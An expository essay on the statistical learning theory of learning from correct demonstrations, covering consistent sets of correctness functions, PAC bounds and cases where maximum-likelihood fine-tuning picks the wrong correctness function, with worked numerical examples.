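# How observed correct answers constrain correctness functions on new inputs

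## Correct answers, candidate correctness functions and new prompts

Learning from correct demonstrations is a problem in statistical learning theory, which studies how many examples a learner needs to handle new cases. The learner sees a list of questions, each with one correct answer, and must then answer questions that were not on the list. Many questions have several correct answers, but the list gives only one of them. The learner must therefore infer what counts as correct from correct examples alone, and usually many different rules fit those examples. For some new questions, all of these rules accept a common answer, but for others they don't, so the examples don't determine what the learner should answer.

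A student asked to show that the first n odd numbers add up to n² can use induction, pair the first term with the last, or build a square of dots out of L-shaped strips, and can word each proof in countless ways. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a single mathematics question as having millions of equally valid written solutions. Suppose the learner sees just one solution, a proof by induction. Three different markers would pass it: one who accepts only proofs by induction, one who accepts any valid proof, and a careless one who checks only the formula in the last line. On the next exercise, these markers disagree about a valid proof that avoids induction and about a page of nonsense that ends in the right formula. They all still pass a valid proof by induction, so a learner who can write one need not know which marker it faces.

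Language models learn from data of this kind during supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model on prompts paired with good answers, often written by human experts. Each prompt typically comes with a single answer. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mathematician's proof establishes one correct answer but gives no information about the others. The same is true of a programmer's code. When people later use the model, any correct answer is enough. For example, a model can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with one complete solution per problem, in any style.

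### The terms

A *prompt* x is an input or question, and y is an answer. A *correctness function* r(x, y) equals 1 if y is a correct answer to x and 0 otherwise. The learner does not know the true correctness function, r\*, but it knows a *candidate class* R, the set of correctness functions it considers possible. The theory assumes that R contains r\* and that every prompt has at least one correct answer.

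Joshi and colleagues suggest thinking of R as all the rules that one neural network design can compute as its weights vary. With N weights of 32 bits each, there are at most 2^(32N) such rules. That number is enormous, but its base-2 logarithm is only 32N, which is why results in this field are useful when they depend on log|R| but not when they depend on |R| itself.

A *demonstration* is a prompt paired with one answer to it. The prompts come independently from a fixed distribution D. The *demonstrator* is the person or system that supplies the answers. It can choose among the correct answers to each prompt in any way, such as always giving the shortest, always using the same method, or picking at random. The learner assumes something about which answers could be correct, but nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among them.

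A *policy* π gives, for each prompt, a probability π(y | x) for each answer. Its *accuracy* is the probability that its answer to a fresh prompt is correct under the true function:

accuracy(π) = average over x from D of Σ_y π(y | x) · r\*(x, y).

Accuracy does not measure how closely a policy resembles the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues show this with an example in which every prompt has two possible answers and the class contains a single correctness function, which accepts both. Any policy therefore has accuracy 1, even without data, but the learner cannot reliably copy the demonstrator. If 2m prompts are equally likely and the learner sees m demonstrations, at least half of the prompts are new to it, and the demonstrator may have chosen either answer on each of those.

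Last comes the *consistent set*: the members of R that accept every demonstrated answer. For demonstrations S = (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m),

Cons(S) = { r in R : r(x_i, y_i) = 1 for every i }.

The consistent set is also called the version space, after Mitchell's *Version Spaces* (1977). Mitchell tracked all the rules that fitted a set of training instances and removed those that conflicted with each new instance. The true function always belongs to the consistent set, because the demonstrator shows only correct answers.

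### Four candidates on three prompts

Suppose there are three prompts, p, q and s, and three possible answers, a, b and c. The candidate class has four members, and the table lists the answers that each accepts.

| Candidate | on p | on q | on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | a | a | a |
| r2 | a, b | a, b | b |
| r3 | a, c | a, c | b, c |
| r4 | b | b | b |

The learner is given one demonstration, (p, a), which shows that a is a correct answer to p. Candidate r4 rejects a on p, so the learner eliminates it. The other three candidates accept a on p and remain possible. The demonstration does not show whether b or c is also correct.

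Next the learner has to answer q, a prompt it has never seen. Candidate r1 accepts only a as an answer to q, r2 accepts a and b, and r3 accepts a and c. One of these three is the true correctness function, and all of them accept a, so a is certain to be correct even though the learner cannot tell which candidate is the true one. Answer b is correct only if r2 is the true function, and c only if r3 is.

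No answer to s is correct under every surviving candidate, because r1 accepts only a and r2 accepts only b. The demonstration gives no reason to think that r2 and r3, which both accept b, are together more likely than r1. The two-to-one majority is therefore not a reason to prefer b, and it also depends on which candidates were listed. The learner can answer a or b with probability 1/2 each, which is right with probability at least 1/2 whichever survivor is true. No policy guarantees more, because the probabilities of a and b cannot both exceed 1/2.

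If the second demonstration is (q, a), it rules out no candidates, however many times it is repeated. All three remaining candidates accept a on q, which is why a was safe there. If it is (s, a) instead, only r1 remains, because r2 and r3 both reject a on s. The learner then knows every correct answer to every prompt, and therefore knows that b is wrong on p, though it has never been shown a wrong answer. It can infer this because the candidate class ties what is correct on s to what is correct on p.

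The learner does not have to narrow the candidates to one, though. If the demonstrator had shown b on s, that would have ruled out r1 and left r2 and r3. Both of these count b as correct on s and a as correct on q, so the learner could answer all three prompts correctly without ever finding out which of the two was true.

Joshi and colleagues state the general pattern. If the remaining candidates share an answer on a prompt, giving that answer cannot be a mistake. If they share none, at least one of them rejects whatever correct answer the demonstrator shows, so the demonstration removes at least one candidate. With four candidates, this can happen at most three times. When the learner already had a safe answer, a demonstration may or may not remove a candidate, depending on which correct answer the demonstrator shows. If r2 is true, showing b on q leaves only r2 in the consistent set, while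 showing a removes no candidates.

### Too strict and too permissive

A demonstration (x, y) removes a candidate r exactly when r(x, y) = 0, meaning that r rejects a correct answer and so is too strict on x. Every removal in the example happened for this reason. Accepting a wrong answer never gets a candidate removed. Suppose r1 is the true function. Then r3 is too permissive on q because it accepts the wrong answer c, and no demonstration on q can reveal this, since the demonstrator never shows wrong answers. The demonstration (s, a) removes r3 only because r3 rejects a on s, not because it also wrongly accepts b and c there.

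Correct demonstrations therefore cannot rule out any candidate that accepts everything the true function accepts. The extreme case is a candidate that accepts every answer to every prompt. If we add it to the table as r5, it remains after (p, a), (s, a) and any other demonstration. In the homework example, this candidate is a marker who gives every answer full marks, even a blank page.

Adding r5 alone to the survivors does not harm a learner that gives only safe answers, because the survivors still share all the answers they shared before. But a learner that relies on a single survivor could pick r5, answer c on q, and be wrong despite agreeing with every demonstration so far. On a prompt like s, which has no safe answer, the learner needs another principle for choosing. The usual one in supervised fine-tuning is maximum likelihood, which chooses the policy that gives the demonstrated answers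 the highest probability, but it can fail even with two candidates.

The study of language has long faced this difficulty. A child hears sentences that speakers use, but seldom hears which sentences they would never use. In the 1960s, Gold asked when a learner can identify a language from examples, and observed that a sample of sentences will never reveal the error of someone who has guessed too large a language. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) quotes this remark and describes how such overgeneral hypotheses stay consistent with new data, which some have taken as a powerful argument that part of grammar is inborn. The paper also describes a way around the problem, which is that absence of evidence can sometimes be evidence of absence. If speakers would often use a form were it allowed, then never hearing it is evidence that the form is not allowed. But this reasoning depends on some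 regularity in what speakers choose to say. When a demonstrator may pick any correct answer for any reason, we can't assume such regularity, so the fact that c has never appeared on q is no evidence that c is wrong.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the same one-sidedness in classification, where a learner sees only positive examples and must then sort points into positive and negative. For example, medical records list confirmed cases of a disease but may leave healthy people unlabelled. The main tool is the closure of the sample, the set of points that every consistent hypothesis accepts. The sample forces every point in the closure to be positive, but no point outside it.

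The same idea applies here if each prompt-answer pair is treated as a point. After (p, a) is observed, the closure in the four-candidate example contains (p, a) and (q, a) but no pair with s, so a is safe on p and q, and no answer is safe on s. Classifying pairs is harder than answering prompts, because a classifier must also label every pair outside the closure as correct or incorrect. Answering requires only one pair in the closure for each prompt, so a problem arises only for prompts that have none.

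Mitchell's method used both positive and negative examples. A single negative example, showing that b is wrong on q, would rule out r2. Some kinds of feedback, such as a verdict on the learner's own answer, provide negative examples, but a demonstration never does.

### When each prompt has one correct answer

In the classical problem, every prompt has exactly one correct answer, and each candidate accepts exactly one answer per prompt. A demonstration that y is correct therefore shows that every other answer to that prompt is wrong. The two faults always occur together, because a candidate that accepts a wrong answer must reject the correct one. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) compares learners that see one correct answer, learners that also find out whether their own answer was right, and learners that see the full set of correct answers. With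 one correct answer per prompt, the three settings are equivalent.

Here fitting the data is enough. Call the error of a candidate the probability that its answer to a fresh prompt is wrong. If the class is finite and the number m of demonstrations satisfies

m ≥ (log|R| + log(1/δ)) / ε,

with natural logarithms, then with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate in the consistent set has error at most ε. The learner can take any of them. Theorists describe such a learner as "probably approximately correct", or PAC: δ measures how probably, ε how approximately.

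Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison credit the bound to Blumer and colleagues (1987) and apply it to rules that classify an object as positive when certain features are present and others absent. With ten features there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules, since a rule can require each feature, forbid it or ignore it. 312 examples are enough for an error of at most 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. With twenty features there are almost 3.5 billion rules, and 532 examples are enough.

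The proof works by elimination, and Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, give it in a few lines:

1. Fix a bad candidate, meaning one with error above ε. On a random prompt its answer is wrong with probability more than ε. The demonstrator has to show the one correct answer, which the candidate rejects. So a single demonstration removes the candidate with probability more than ε.
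2. The demonstrations are independent, so the candidate survives m of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |R| bad candidates, so the probability that even one survives is at most |R| · e^(−εm).
4. This is at most δ as soon as m reaches the bound.

Step 2 relies on step 1 fixing the candidate before any data arrive. The learner chooses its candidate for fitting the data, so the probability that this candidate fits them is 1. Schapire and Mittal therefore warn against applying step 2 directly to the chosen candidate, which would remove |R| from the bound. The bound includes log|R| because it has to cover every bad candidate the learner might have ended up with.

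Step 1 fails when prompts have several correct answers, because a candidate function can lead to wrong answers and still accept everything the demonstrator shows. Hanneke and colleagues give an example in which the true function accepts answers 1 and 2 on every prompt, a rival function accepts 2 and 3, and the demonstrator always shows 2. No number of demonstrations can rule out the rival, yet a learner that relies on it and answers 3 is wrong every time. Steps 2 to 4 depend on step 1, so they no longer apply.

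Part of the argument still works if we change the definition of a bad candidate. Joshi and colleagues call a candidate bad if, on more than a fraction ε of prompts, it has no accepted answer in common with the true function. On those prompts the candidate rejects whatever the demonstrator shows, so step 1 holds again and the rest of the argument works with the same number of demonstrations. The weaker conclusion is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every survivor shares at least one accepted answer with the true function on all but a fraction ε of prompts. The rival that accepts 2 and 3 meets this condition, since it shares the answer 2 with the true function on every prompt. When there is a shared answer, a learner that picks at random from the survivor's list of accepted answers will choose one with probability at least one over the length of the list. This guarantee is of some use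 for a list of two answers, but almost none for a list of a million proofs.

Considering all the remaining candidate functions together does not always help either. Suppose there are three, and on a new prompt they accept the answer sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Any two share an answer, so each candidate overlaps with the true function, whichever of the three that is. But the three have no answer in common, so any answer the learner gives is wrong under at least one of them.

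## Two correctness functions that maximum likelihood cannot tell apart

Every learner risks a mistake when the remaining candidates share no answer, but maximum likelihood can fail even on the much easier problem where they share an answer on every prompt. Joshi and colleagues prove this in the first theorem of their paper, using two candidates and two possible answers, 0 and 1. On every prompt, the strict candidate, r₀, accepts only 0, while the permissive candidate, r₀₁, accepts both 0 and 1. The strict one is true, so the demonstrator always shows 0. A learner that always answers 0 is right every time and needs no demonstrations, because both candidates accept 0.

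To use maximum likelihood, the learner must first choose which policies to compare. Joshi and colleagues start with the most natural collection, Π_R. A policy belongs to Π_R if some candidate in R accepts every answer the policy ever gives. The demonstrator belongs because the true function accepts all of its answers. In this example, every other policy belongs too, because r₀₁ accepts everything.

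The likelihood of a policy is the product of the probabilities it gives to the demonstrated answers. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and since every demonstrated answer is 0, the sum is

log-likelihood(π) = Σ_i log π(y_i | x_i) = Σ over seen prompts x of N_x · log π(0 | x),

where N_x is the number of times prompt x appears among the demonstrations. No term is positive, and a term equals 0 only when π(0 | x) = 1. The highest possible log-likelihood is therefore 0, and a policy reaches it exactly when it always answers 0 on the prompts in the demonstrations. The sum contains no term for any other prompt, so the policy can do anything there without lowering its likelihood.

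Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely prompts and 100 demonstrations. The demonstrations cover about 95 different prompts on average, because some prompts come up more than once. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Log-likelihood | Accuracy when r₀ is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 on every prompt | 0 | 100% |
| 0 on seen prompts, a fair coin on the rest | 0 | at most 55% |
| 0 on seen prompts, 1 on the rest | 0 | at most 10% |
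| a fair coin on every prompt | −69.3 | 50% |

The top three policies all maximise the likelihood, though their accuracies range from 10 to 100 per cent. Flipping a coin on every prompt has a far lower likelihood than answering 1 on all the unseen prompts, but is right at least five times as often.

With these 1,000 prompts, more data would eventually help, because 5,000 demonstrations cover over 99 per cent of them and the learner could answer from memory. Joshi and colleagues rule this out by letting the number of prompts grow with the number of demonstrations. For m demonstrations and any target accuracy ε, however small, they take m/ε equally likely prompts, rounded up. The policy that answers 1 on all unseen prompts then has accuracy at most ε for every possible sample. The two candidates and the demonstrator stay the same, so no fixed number of demonstrations is enough. If each prompt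 had a single correct answer, 37 demonstrations would be enough to choose between two candidates with an error of at most 10 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, however many prompts there were. Mostly unseen prompts are also the relevant case for language models, since people rarely ask a question in exactly the words of a training prompt.

The same thing happens with any candidate class. On a prompt it has seen, a maximiser over Π_R reproduces the frequencies of the demonstrated answers. For example, if a prompt appeared three times, twice with a and once with b, the maximiser answers a with probability 2/3 and b with 1/3. On a new prompt, it can give any answer that one particular member of the consistent set accepts. Joshi and colleagues conclude that for new prompts, maximising the likelihood over Π_R is no better than trusting an arbitrary consistent candidate. With r₀ and r₀₁, that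 candidate may be the permissive one.

The theorem establishes only that some maximiser fails. The policy that always answers 0 is also a maximiser, and it has perfect accuracy. Both policies have the same likelihood, so the result depends on how the learner breaks the tie. A learner that preferred policies with the same answer for every input would do perfectly here, but that preference is a separate assumption about the problem. For a neural network, the architecture and training procedure break the tie, and only experiments can show which policy they favour.

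### When the demonstrator comes from a small class

There is also a strong result in favour of maximum likelihood. Suppose the learner has a finite class Π of policies and the demonstrator's own policy is one of them. Suppose also that the demonstrator is always correct. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in Π with the highest likelihood satisfies

error ≤ 6 log(2|Π|/δ) / m.

The learner needs no class of correctness functions for this. The bound holds under any definition of correctness by which the demonstrator is always right. Joshi and colleagues take the argument from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), a study of learning by imitation in tasks with many steps. The argument is that maximum likelihood picks a policy close to the demonstrator, and such a policy is rarely wrong because the demonstrator is always right.

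Closeness here means a small squared Hellinger distance. For two probability distributions P and Q,

D²(P, Q) = Σ_z (√P(z) − √Q(z))².

Each z is a prompt together with an answer. P gives the probabilities of these pairs when the learner answers random prompts, and Q gives them when the demonstrator does. D² is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if no pair is possible under both.

Foster and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood policy has D² of at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/m. The reasoning resembles the elimination proof for prompts with one correct answer:

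1. Fix a policy π at squared distance D² from the demonstrator. For one random demonstration, divide the probability that π gives to the shown answer by the probability that the demonstrator gave to it. The square root of this ratio is 1 − D²/2 on average.
2. The demonstrations are independent, so the square root of the ratio for all m of them together averages (1 − D²/2)^m, which is at most e^(−mD²/2).
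3. If π has at least as high a likelihood as the demonstrator, the combined ratio is at least 1. A quantity that is never negative and has average A reaches 1 with probability at most A. So π matches the demonstrator's likelihood with probability at most e^(−mD²/2).
4. Add up these probabilities for all policies in Π with D² above 2 log(|Π|/δ)/m. The total is at most δ. The demonstrator is itself in Π, so the winning policy has to match its likelihood, and with probability at least 1 − δ only policies within that distance do.

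In the earlier proof, a single demonstration could eliminate a bad candidate. Here a bad policy may give every demonstrated answer some probability and so never be eliminated, but its likelihood shrinks relative to the demonstrator's as demonstrations accumulate.

The learner's error is at most D². The demonstrator never produces a pair z with a wrong answer, so for each such pair Q(z) = 0 and the term (√P(z) − √Q(z))² equals P(z). These terms sum to the probability that the learner answers wrongly, and the remaining terms of D² can't be negative.

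With a class of 1,000,000 policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the general bound is 6 log(2 × 1,000,000 / 0.05) / 1,000 ≈ 6 × 17.5 / 1,000 ≈ 0.105. So with 95 per cent confidence, maximum likelihood is wrong on at most about 10.5 per cent of new prompts. The constants 6 and 2 come from a more general theorem, which also covers infinite classes and demonstrators outside the class. The four steps above give a tighter bound of 2 log(|Π|/δ)/m, or about 3.4 per cent. Increasing the class from a million policies to a trillion raises the general bound only to about 19 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent for a million policies takes about 10,500 demonstrations.

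This guarantee doesn't contradict the failure with r₀ and r₀₁. The policy that failed there answers 0 on exactly the sampled prompts, so it could only be chosen after seeing the sample. Suppose we fix in advance a policy that answers 0 on 100 particular prompts and 1 on the other 900. It maximises the likelihood only if all 100 demonstrations fall on its 100 prompts, which has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A class of a million such policies would almost certainly contain none that fits. But Π_R contains such a policy for every possible sample, so one always fits.

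The bound shows the same thing. Even if each policy can only answer 0, answer 1 or flip a fair coin on each prompt, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ policies for 1,000 prompts. With 100 demonstrations, the bound on the error is about 66, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1. The bound reaches 0.1 only after about 66,000 demonstrations, when the learner has almost certainly seen every prompt many times.

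The guarantee also weakens if the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes. Q(z) is then no longer 0 for every wrong answer, so the short argument from distance to accuracy fails. Joshi and colleagues show that the learner's accuracy falls short of the demonstrator's by at most the square root of the earlier bound. In the worked case, the bound rises from 0.105 to about 0.32. When the demonstrator is rarely wrong, a finer analysis by Foster and colleagues gives a bound between the two.

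The result also applies to language models, which produce an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a developer who minimises the log-loss on each next token also maximises the likelihood of whole answers. Foster and colleagues remove the factor for length that older analyses of imitation included to allow for small errors building up over a long answer. They can remove it when the score for the whole answer is bounded, as it is when an answer is either correct or not. Length then matters only if longer answers require a larger class of policies. In their small experiments with text generation, the imitator's performance depended little on length.

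### Modelling correctness or modelling the demonstrator

The example with r₀ and r₀₁ assumes that the learner has a small class R containing the true correctness function, and it allows the demonstrator to choose among correct answers in any way. The guarantee instead assumes that the learner has a small class Π containing the demonstrator, and it places no restriction on what counts as correct. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) draws the same distinction between earlier work on imitation and its own method, which uses a known class R and does not try to fit the demonstrator's distribution of answers.

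For mathematics homework, a class R must include a correct description of what makes a proof valid, while a class Π must include an accurate model of the particular students who wrote the proofs, down to how often they use induction and how they word each line. Joshi and colleagues argue that the assumption about R is strictly weaker when the demonstrator is always correct. Any method that learns from correct demonstrations for every small R can also do so for every small Π.

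Each policy in Π defines a correctness function that accepts exactly the answers the policy might give. There are at most |Π| such functions, so the candidate class is small. The demonstrator's function may be stricter than the true one. For example, if the demonstrator proves everything by induction, this function rejects correct proofs that use other methods. But it accepts only answers the demonstrator might give, all of which are correct. A learner that does well under this function therefore does at least as well under the true one, even if the true one is not in the class.

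The same method doesn't work in the other direction. Even if R is small, the class Π_R is infinite whenever some candidate accepts two answers to a prompt. The learner could shrink Π_R to one policy per candidate, such as the policy that picks evenly among the accepted answers, but the class would then exclude any demonstrator who chooses answers differently.

This comparison requires the demonstrator to always be correct. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the function built from its policy accepts them, so the argument fails. The weaker assumption is also not necessarily easier to use, because after pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, a developer has a policy ready to fine-tune but no ready-made class of correctness functions. Joshi and colleagues leave open which class to use in practice.

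The bounds also don't predict how much data a real model needs. For a network with a billion 32-bit weights, the guarantee for maximum likelihood gives an error below 1 only after about 133 billion demonstrations. Bounds that count correctness functions instead of policies have the same problem. For some simple families of policies, Foster and colleagues get better bounds, which use the number of adjustable parameters instead of the logarithm of the class size.

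Much therefore depends on how well a trained network can represent the writers of its training data. Fine-tuning data often come from many writers with different habits, though the same standard of correctness can apply to all of them. A large network may still represent this mixture closely, so the effect of a small mismatch matters. When no policy in Π matches the demonstrator exactly, the bound of Foster and colleagues gains an extra term. For a demonstrator who always gives the same answer to the same prompt, this term is twice the logarithm of the average of 1/π(y | x), where y is the demonstrator's answer and π is the policy in Π that makes the term smallest.

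If the best policy gives each demonstrated answer probability 0.95, the extra term is about 0.10, which roughly doubles the bound in the worked case. If the policy instead gives probability 0.99 to each token of a 500-token answer, it is nearly right at every token, but the whole answer has probability below 0.01. The extra term is then about 10, which makes the bound useless.

Part of this problem would remain even with a better proof. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives a sharper analysis of log-loss training when the demonstrator lies outside the class. The error due to this mismatch can grow by a factor of roughly H log W, where H is the number of steps, or tokens, and W limits how much the policies' probabilities can differ at each step. Changing the algorithm can reduce this factor considerably, but in the worst case it still grows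 at least in proportion to H for any method that trains by next-token prediction.

### Answering correctly when copying is impossible

A learner that only has to answer correctly does not need to copy the demonstrator at all. The clearest case is the earlier example, where both possible answers, 0 and 1, are correct on every prompt. For this example, Joshi and colleagues calculate how badly any learner that tries to copy the demonstrator must do. They measure its error by the total variation distance, which for two answers is the difference between the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator give to answer 0.

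As before, there are 2m equally likely prompts and m demonstrations. For each prompt, flip a coin to decide which answer the demonstrator always gives. Suppose the learner answers 0 with probability p on a prompt it hasn't seen. The distance on that prompt is 1 − p if the demonstrator's answer is 0, and p if it is 1, so the average over the coin flip is 1/2 whatever p is. At least half of the prompts are unseen, so the average distance over all prompts is at least 1/4. Since this is an average over all the demonstrators the coin flips could produce, every learning method has an expected distance of at least 1/4 from at least one of them. Increasing m doesn't help, because the number of prompts increases with it.

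The guarantee for maximum likelihood gives no useful bound here either. There are 2^(2m) possible demonstrators, so log |Π| grows in proportion to m, and the bound stays above 8 for any number of demonstrations. Maximum likelihood still has perfect accuracy in this example because every answer is correct. If r₀ is the true function, maximum likelihood is just as free in how it answers unseen prompts, and its accuracy can fall almost to zero. A method that works for every small R therefore can't rely on copying the demonstrator.

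One could object that people sometimes care about the distribution of answers, for example when a question has no agreed answer and a model should reflect the range of opinion. Joshi and colleagues reply that a fuller answer that expresses the uncertainty would serve the user better than one opinion picked at random in the right proportions. They also cite work by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala to suggest that matching a distribution can conflict with answering accurately.

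## One prompt where likelihood picks the wrong list of correct answers

Maximum likelihood over Π_R fails because that class contains a policy for every possible way of choosing among accepted answers. A natural repair is to keep only one policy for each candidate r in R. Joshi and colleagues consider the simplest choice, a policy π_r that picks evenly among the answers r accepts. If r accepts n_r(x) answers to prompt x, π_r gives each of them probability 1/n_r(x) and every other answer probability 0. This requires the lists of accepted answers to be finite, but the class now has no more policies than R has candidates.

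The likelihood of π_r is 0 if r rejects any demonstrated answer. Otherwise it is

1/n_r(x₁) × 1/n_r(x₂) × … × 1/n_r(x_m).

This product depends only on the lengths of the lists, so once a candidate accepts every demonstration, it doesn't matter which other answers it accepts. The learner therefore picks the consistent candidate whose lists on the training prompts have the smallest product of lengths. With a single prompt, that is the candidate with the shortest list.

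Choosing the correctness function by likelihood would solve the case of the strict r₀ and the permissive r₀₁. When all m demonstrated answers are 0, the policy for r₀ has likelihood 1 and the policy for r₀₁ has likelihood 2^(−m), so one demonstration is enough to choose r₀. This choice is harmless even if r₀₁ is true, because 0 is correct under both.

The repair also works when the demonstrator chooses each correct answer with equal probability. The demonstrator's policy is then in the class, so the earlier guarantee for maximum likelihood applies with |R| in place of |Π|.

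### Ten accepted answers against eleven

Without that assumption, the repair can fail on a single prompt. Joshi and colleagues prove this for two candidates whose lists differ in length by one. The table shows lists of ten and eleven answers that share only y\*.

| Candidate | Accepted answers | Probability its policy gives y\* | Accuracy of its policy when r₁₁ is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁₀ | y\*, a₁, …, a₉ | 1/10 | 10% |
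| r₁₁ | y\*, b₁, …, b₁₀ | 1/11 | 100% |

The longer list is the true one, and the demonstrator always shows y\*. After m demonstrations, the policy for r₁₀ has likelihood (1/10)^m and the policy for r₁₁ has likelihood (1/11)^m. The policy for the wrong list therefore has the higher likelihood by a factor of 1.1^m, which is about 2.6 after 10 demonstrations, 117 after 50 and 13,800 after 100. The learner adopts the policy for r₁₀, so it answers y\* one time in ten and gives a wrong answer the other nine times.

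With r₀ and r₀₁, maximum likelihood over Π_R went wrong only on new prompts, and only if the learner broke a tie badly. Here there is no tie, and the learner fails on a prompt it has seen 50 times. It could have answered that prompt correctly without any demonstrations by giving y\*, which both candidates accept.

On this prompt, maximising over Π_R would have worked, but only because the learner would have memorised the demonstrator's answer, y\*, and always given it. Suppose instead that there are many prompts, and the two candidates accept lists of this form on each. The likelihood ratio after m demonstrations is still 1.1^m, and the policy for r₁₀ is still 10 per cent accurate, on both old and new prompts.

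Accuracy falls as the lists get longer. With lists of s and s + 1 answers, it is 1/s, so it is 1 per cent for lists of 100 and 101. After 50 demonstrations, the evidence then favours the wrong list by only about 1.6 to 1, but maximum likelihood picks the list with the higher likelihood, however small the margin.

### Demonstrators with habits

The repair fails because it assumes the demonstrator picks evenly among the correct answers. If that were so and r₁₁ were true, each demonstration would have a 10 in 11 chance of showing a b answer, which would eliminate r₁₀. The chance of r₁₀ surviving two demonstrations would be 1 in 121.

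Fifty demonstrations of y\* fit both policies poorly. The policy for r₁₀ would produce them with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, and the policy for r₁₁ with probability of about 10⁻⁵². Neither policy describes this demonstrator, but maximum likelihood only compares the two with each other. The bound of Foster and colleagues for a demonstrator outside the class has an extra term for this misfit. Here that term is 2 log 10, or about 4.6, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything about the error.

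Occasional b answers would help the learner. If the demonstrator showed one 1 per cent of the time, the probability that r₁₀ had not been ruled out would be 0.61 after 50 demonstrations and about 0.05 after 300. Likelihood fails at every m only if the demonstrator never shows a b answer.

Real demonstrators don't choose evenly among correct answers. In *De-anonymizing programmers via code stylometry*, Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015) trained a classifier to tell which of 1,600 programmers had written a piece of code, and it was right 94 per cent of the time. The code came from the programming competition Google Code Jam. According to Princeton CITP's *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015), the researchers chose it because contestants try to solve the same sequence of problems, which helps separate a programmer's style from the content of the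 task. If all the contestants picked evenly from the same set of working programs, no classifier could beat guessing.

Language models often supply training answers for other models, and their answers also have characteristic patterns. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which of several models had written each response to the same prompts. Even among four sizes of one model family, Qwen-2.5, the classifier was right 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

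These results rule out even choice, but they don't show that maximum likelihood fails on real data as it does with r₁₀ and r₁₁. That failure would require demonstrators to leave out most of the correct answers and a wrong candidate to accept every answer they show.

### The size principle

Psychologists who model concept learning call the preference for short lists the *size principle*. When several concepts fit the examples, the learner gives more weight to those with fewer members, and this preference grows with each example. If someone draws numbers at random from a hidden set and the first four are 20, 60, 40 and 80, the set is more likely to be the multiples of 20 than the even numbers, because four random even numbers would rarely all be multiples of 20.

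The argument depends on how the examples were chosen. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, describe two assumptions a learner can make about this. Under *strong sampling*, examples are drawn from the true concept, in the simplest case uniformly and independently. In that case, an example has probability 1/|h| under a concept h with |h| members, which is the likelihood in the one-policy-per-candidate repair. Under *weak sampling*, an example only rules out the concepts it doesn't fit, and the learner's relative confidence in the remaining concepts doesn't change.

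Navarro and colleagues think that strong sampling is seldom literally true, and illustrate this with someone learning how strong beer is. The first four beers are two Victoria Bitters, a Tooheys New and a Coopers Pale Ale, all with 4.5 or 4.6 per cent alcohol. If these were independent draws from all the world's beers, they would be strong evidence that every beer has between 4 and 5 per cent. But the second Victoria Bitter adds no information, and all three brands are Australian and often sold in the same places, so the drinker shouldn't be very surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5 per cent. The 50 demonstrations of y\* likewise repeat one answer and shouldn't be treated as 50 independent draws.

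They propose a compromise in which each example is strongly sampled with probability θ and otherwise says nothing about the size of the concept. If there are |X| possible examples, the likelihood of one that fits h is

(1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|.

For r₁₀ and r₁₁, |X| is 20 because there are 20 possible answers. With θ = 0.1, the odds in favour of r₁₀ after 50 demonstrations are about 2.3 to 1 instead of 117 to 1. They still grow with more demonstrations, reaching roughly 148 to 1 after 300. The learner therefore becomes confident in the wrong list more slowly, but avoids doing so only if θ is exactly 0. At θ = 0, it has no preference for short lists, so it can no longer distinguish r₀ from r₀₁.

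People seem to adjust their assumption to the situation. In an experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, participants learned a new word from three examples of the same narrow kind. Either a teacher who knew the word chose the examples, or the participants picked two of them and learned that they had guessed right. Participants applied the word more narrowly when the teacher had chosen, although the examples were the same. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the experiment five times and found the same effect overall, but much smaller. The difference between the groups was 1.49 standard deviations in the original study, which had 14 adults. In the first repetition, with 195 participants, it was 0.17, too small to distinguish from chance. Navarro and colleagues found in two experiments that most people's answers fitted some mixture of strong and weak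 sampling, with large differences from person to person.

In the ten-and-eleven case, part of the error also comes from committing to one candidate. A Bayesian learner could instead score each answer by adding up the probabilities of the candidates that accept it. After 50 demonstrations, it would give y\* probability 1 of being correct, since both candidates accept it, and each of the a answers about 0.99, so it would correctly choose y\*. But because it is confident in r₁₀, it would still choose wrongly on any prompt where the two lists had no answer in common.

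### When the strictest consistent candidate is a good choice

There are two situations in which a learner can safely prefer short lists. One is when the demonstrator gives every correct answer a reasonable chance of appearing. On a single prompt, the reason is simple:

1. Let the true list have L answers, and suppose the demonstrator picks evenly. A candidate that leaves out more than a tenth of the true list rejects each demonstration with probability above 1/10, so enough demonstrations will almost certainly eliminate every such candidate.
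2. Each remaining candidate then accepts at least 0.9L correct answers.
3. The true candidate is among those that remain, so the shortest remaining list has at most L answers. At least nine tenths of them are correct.

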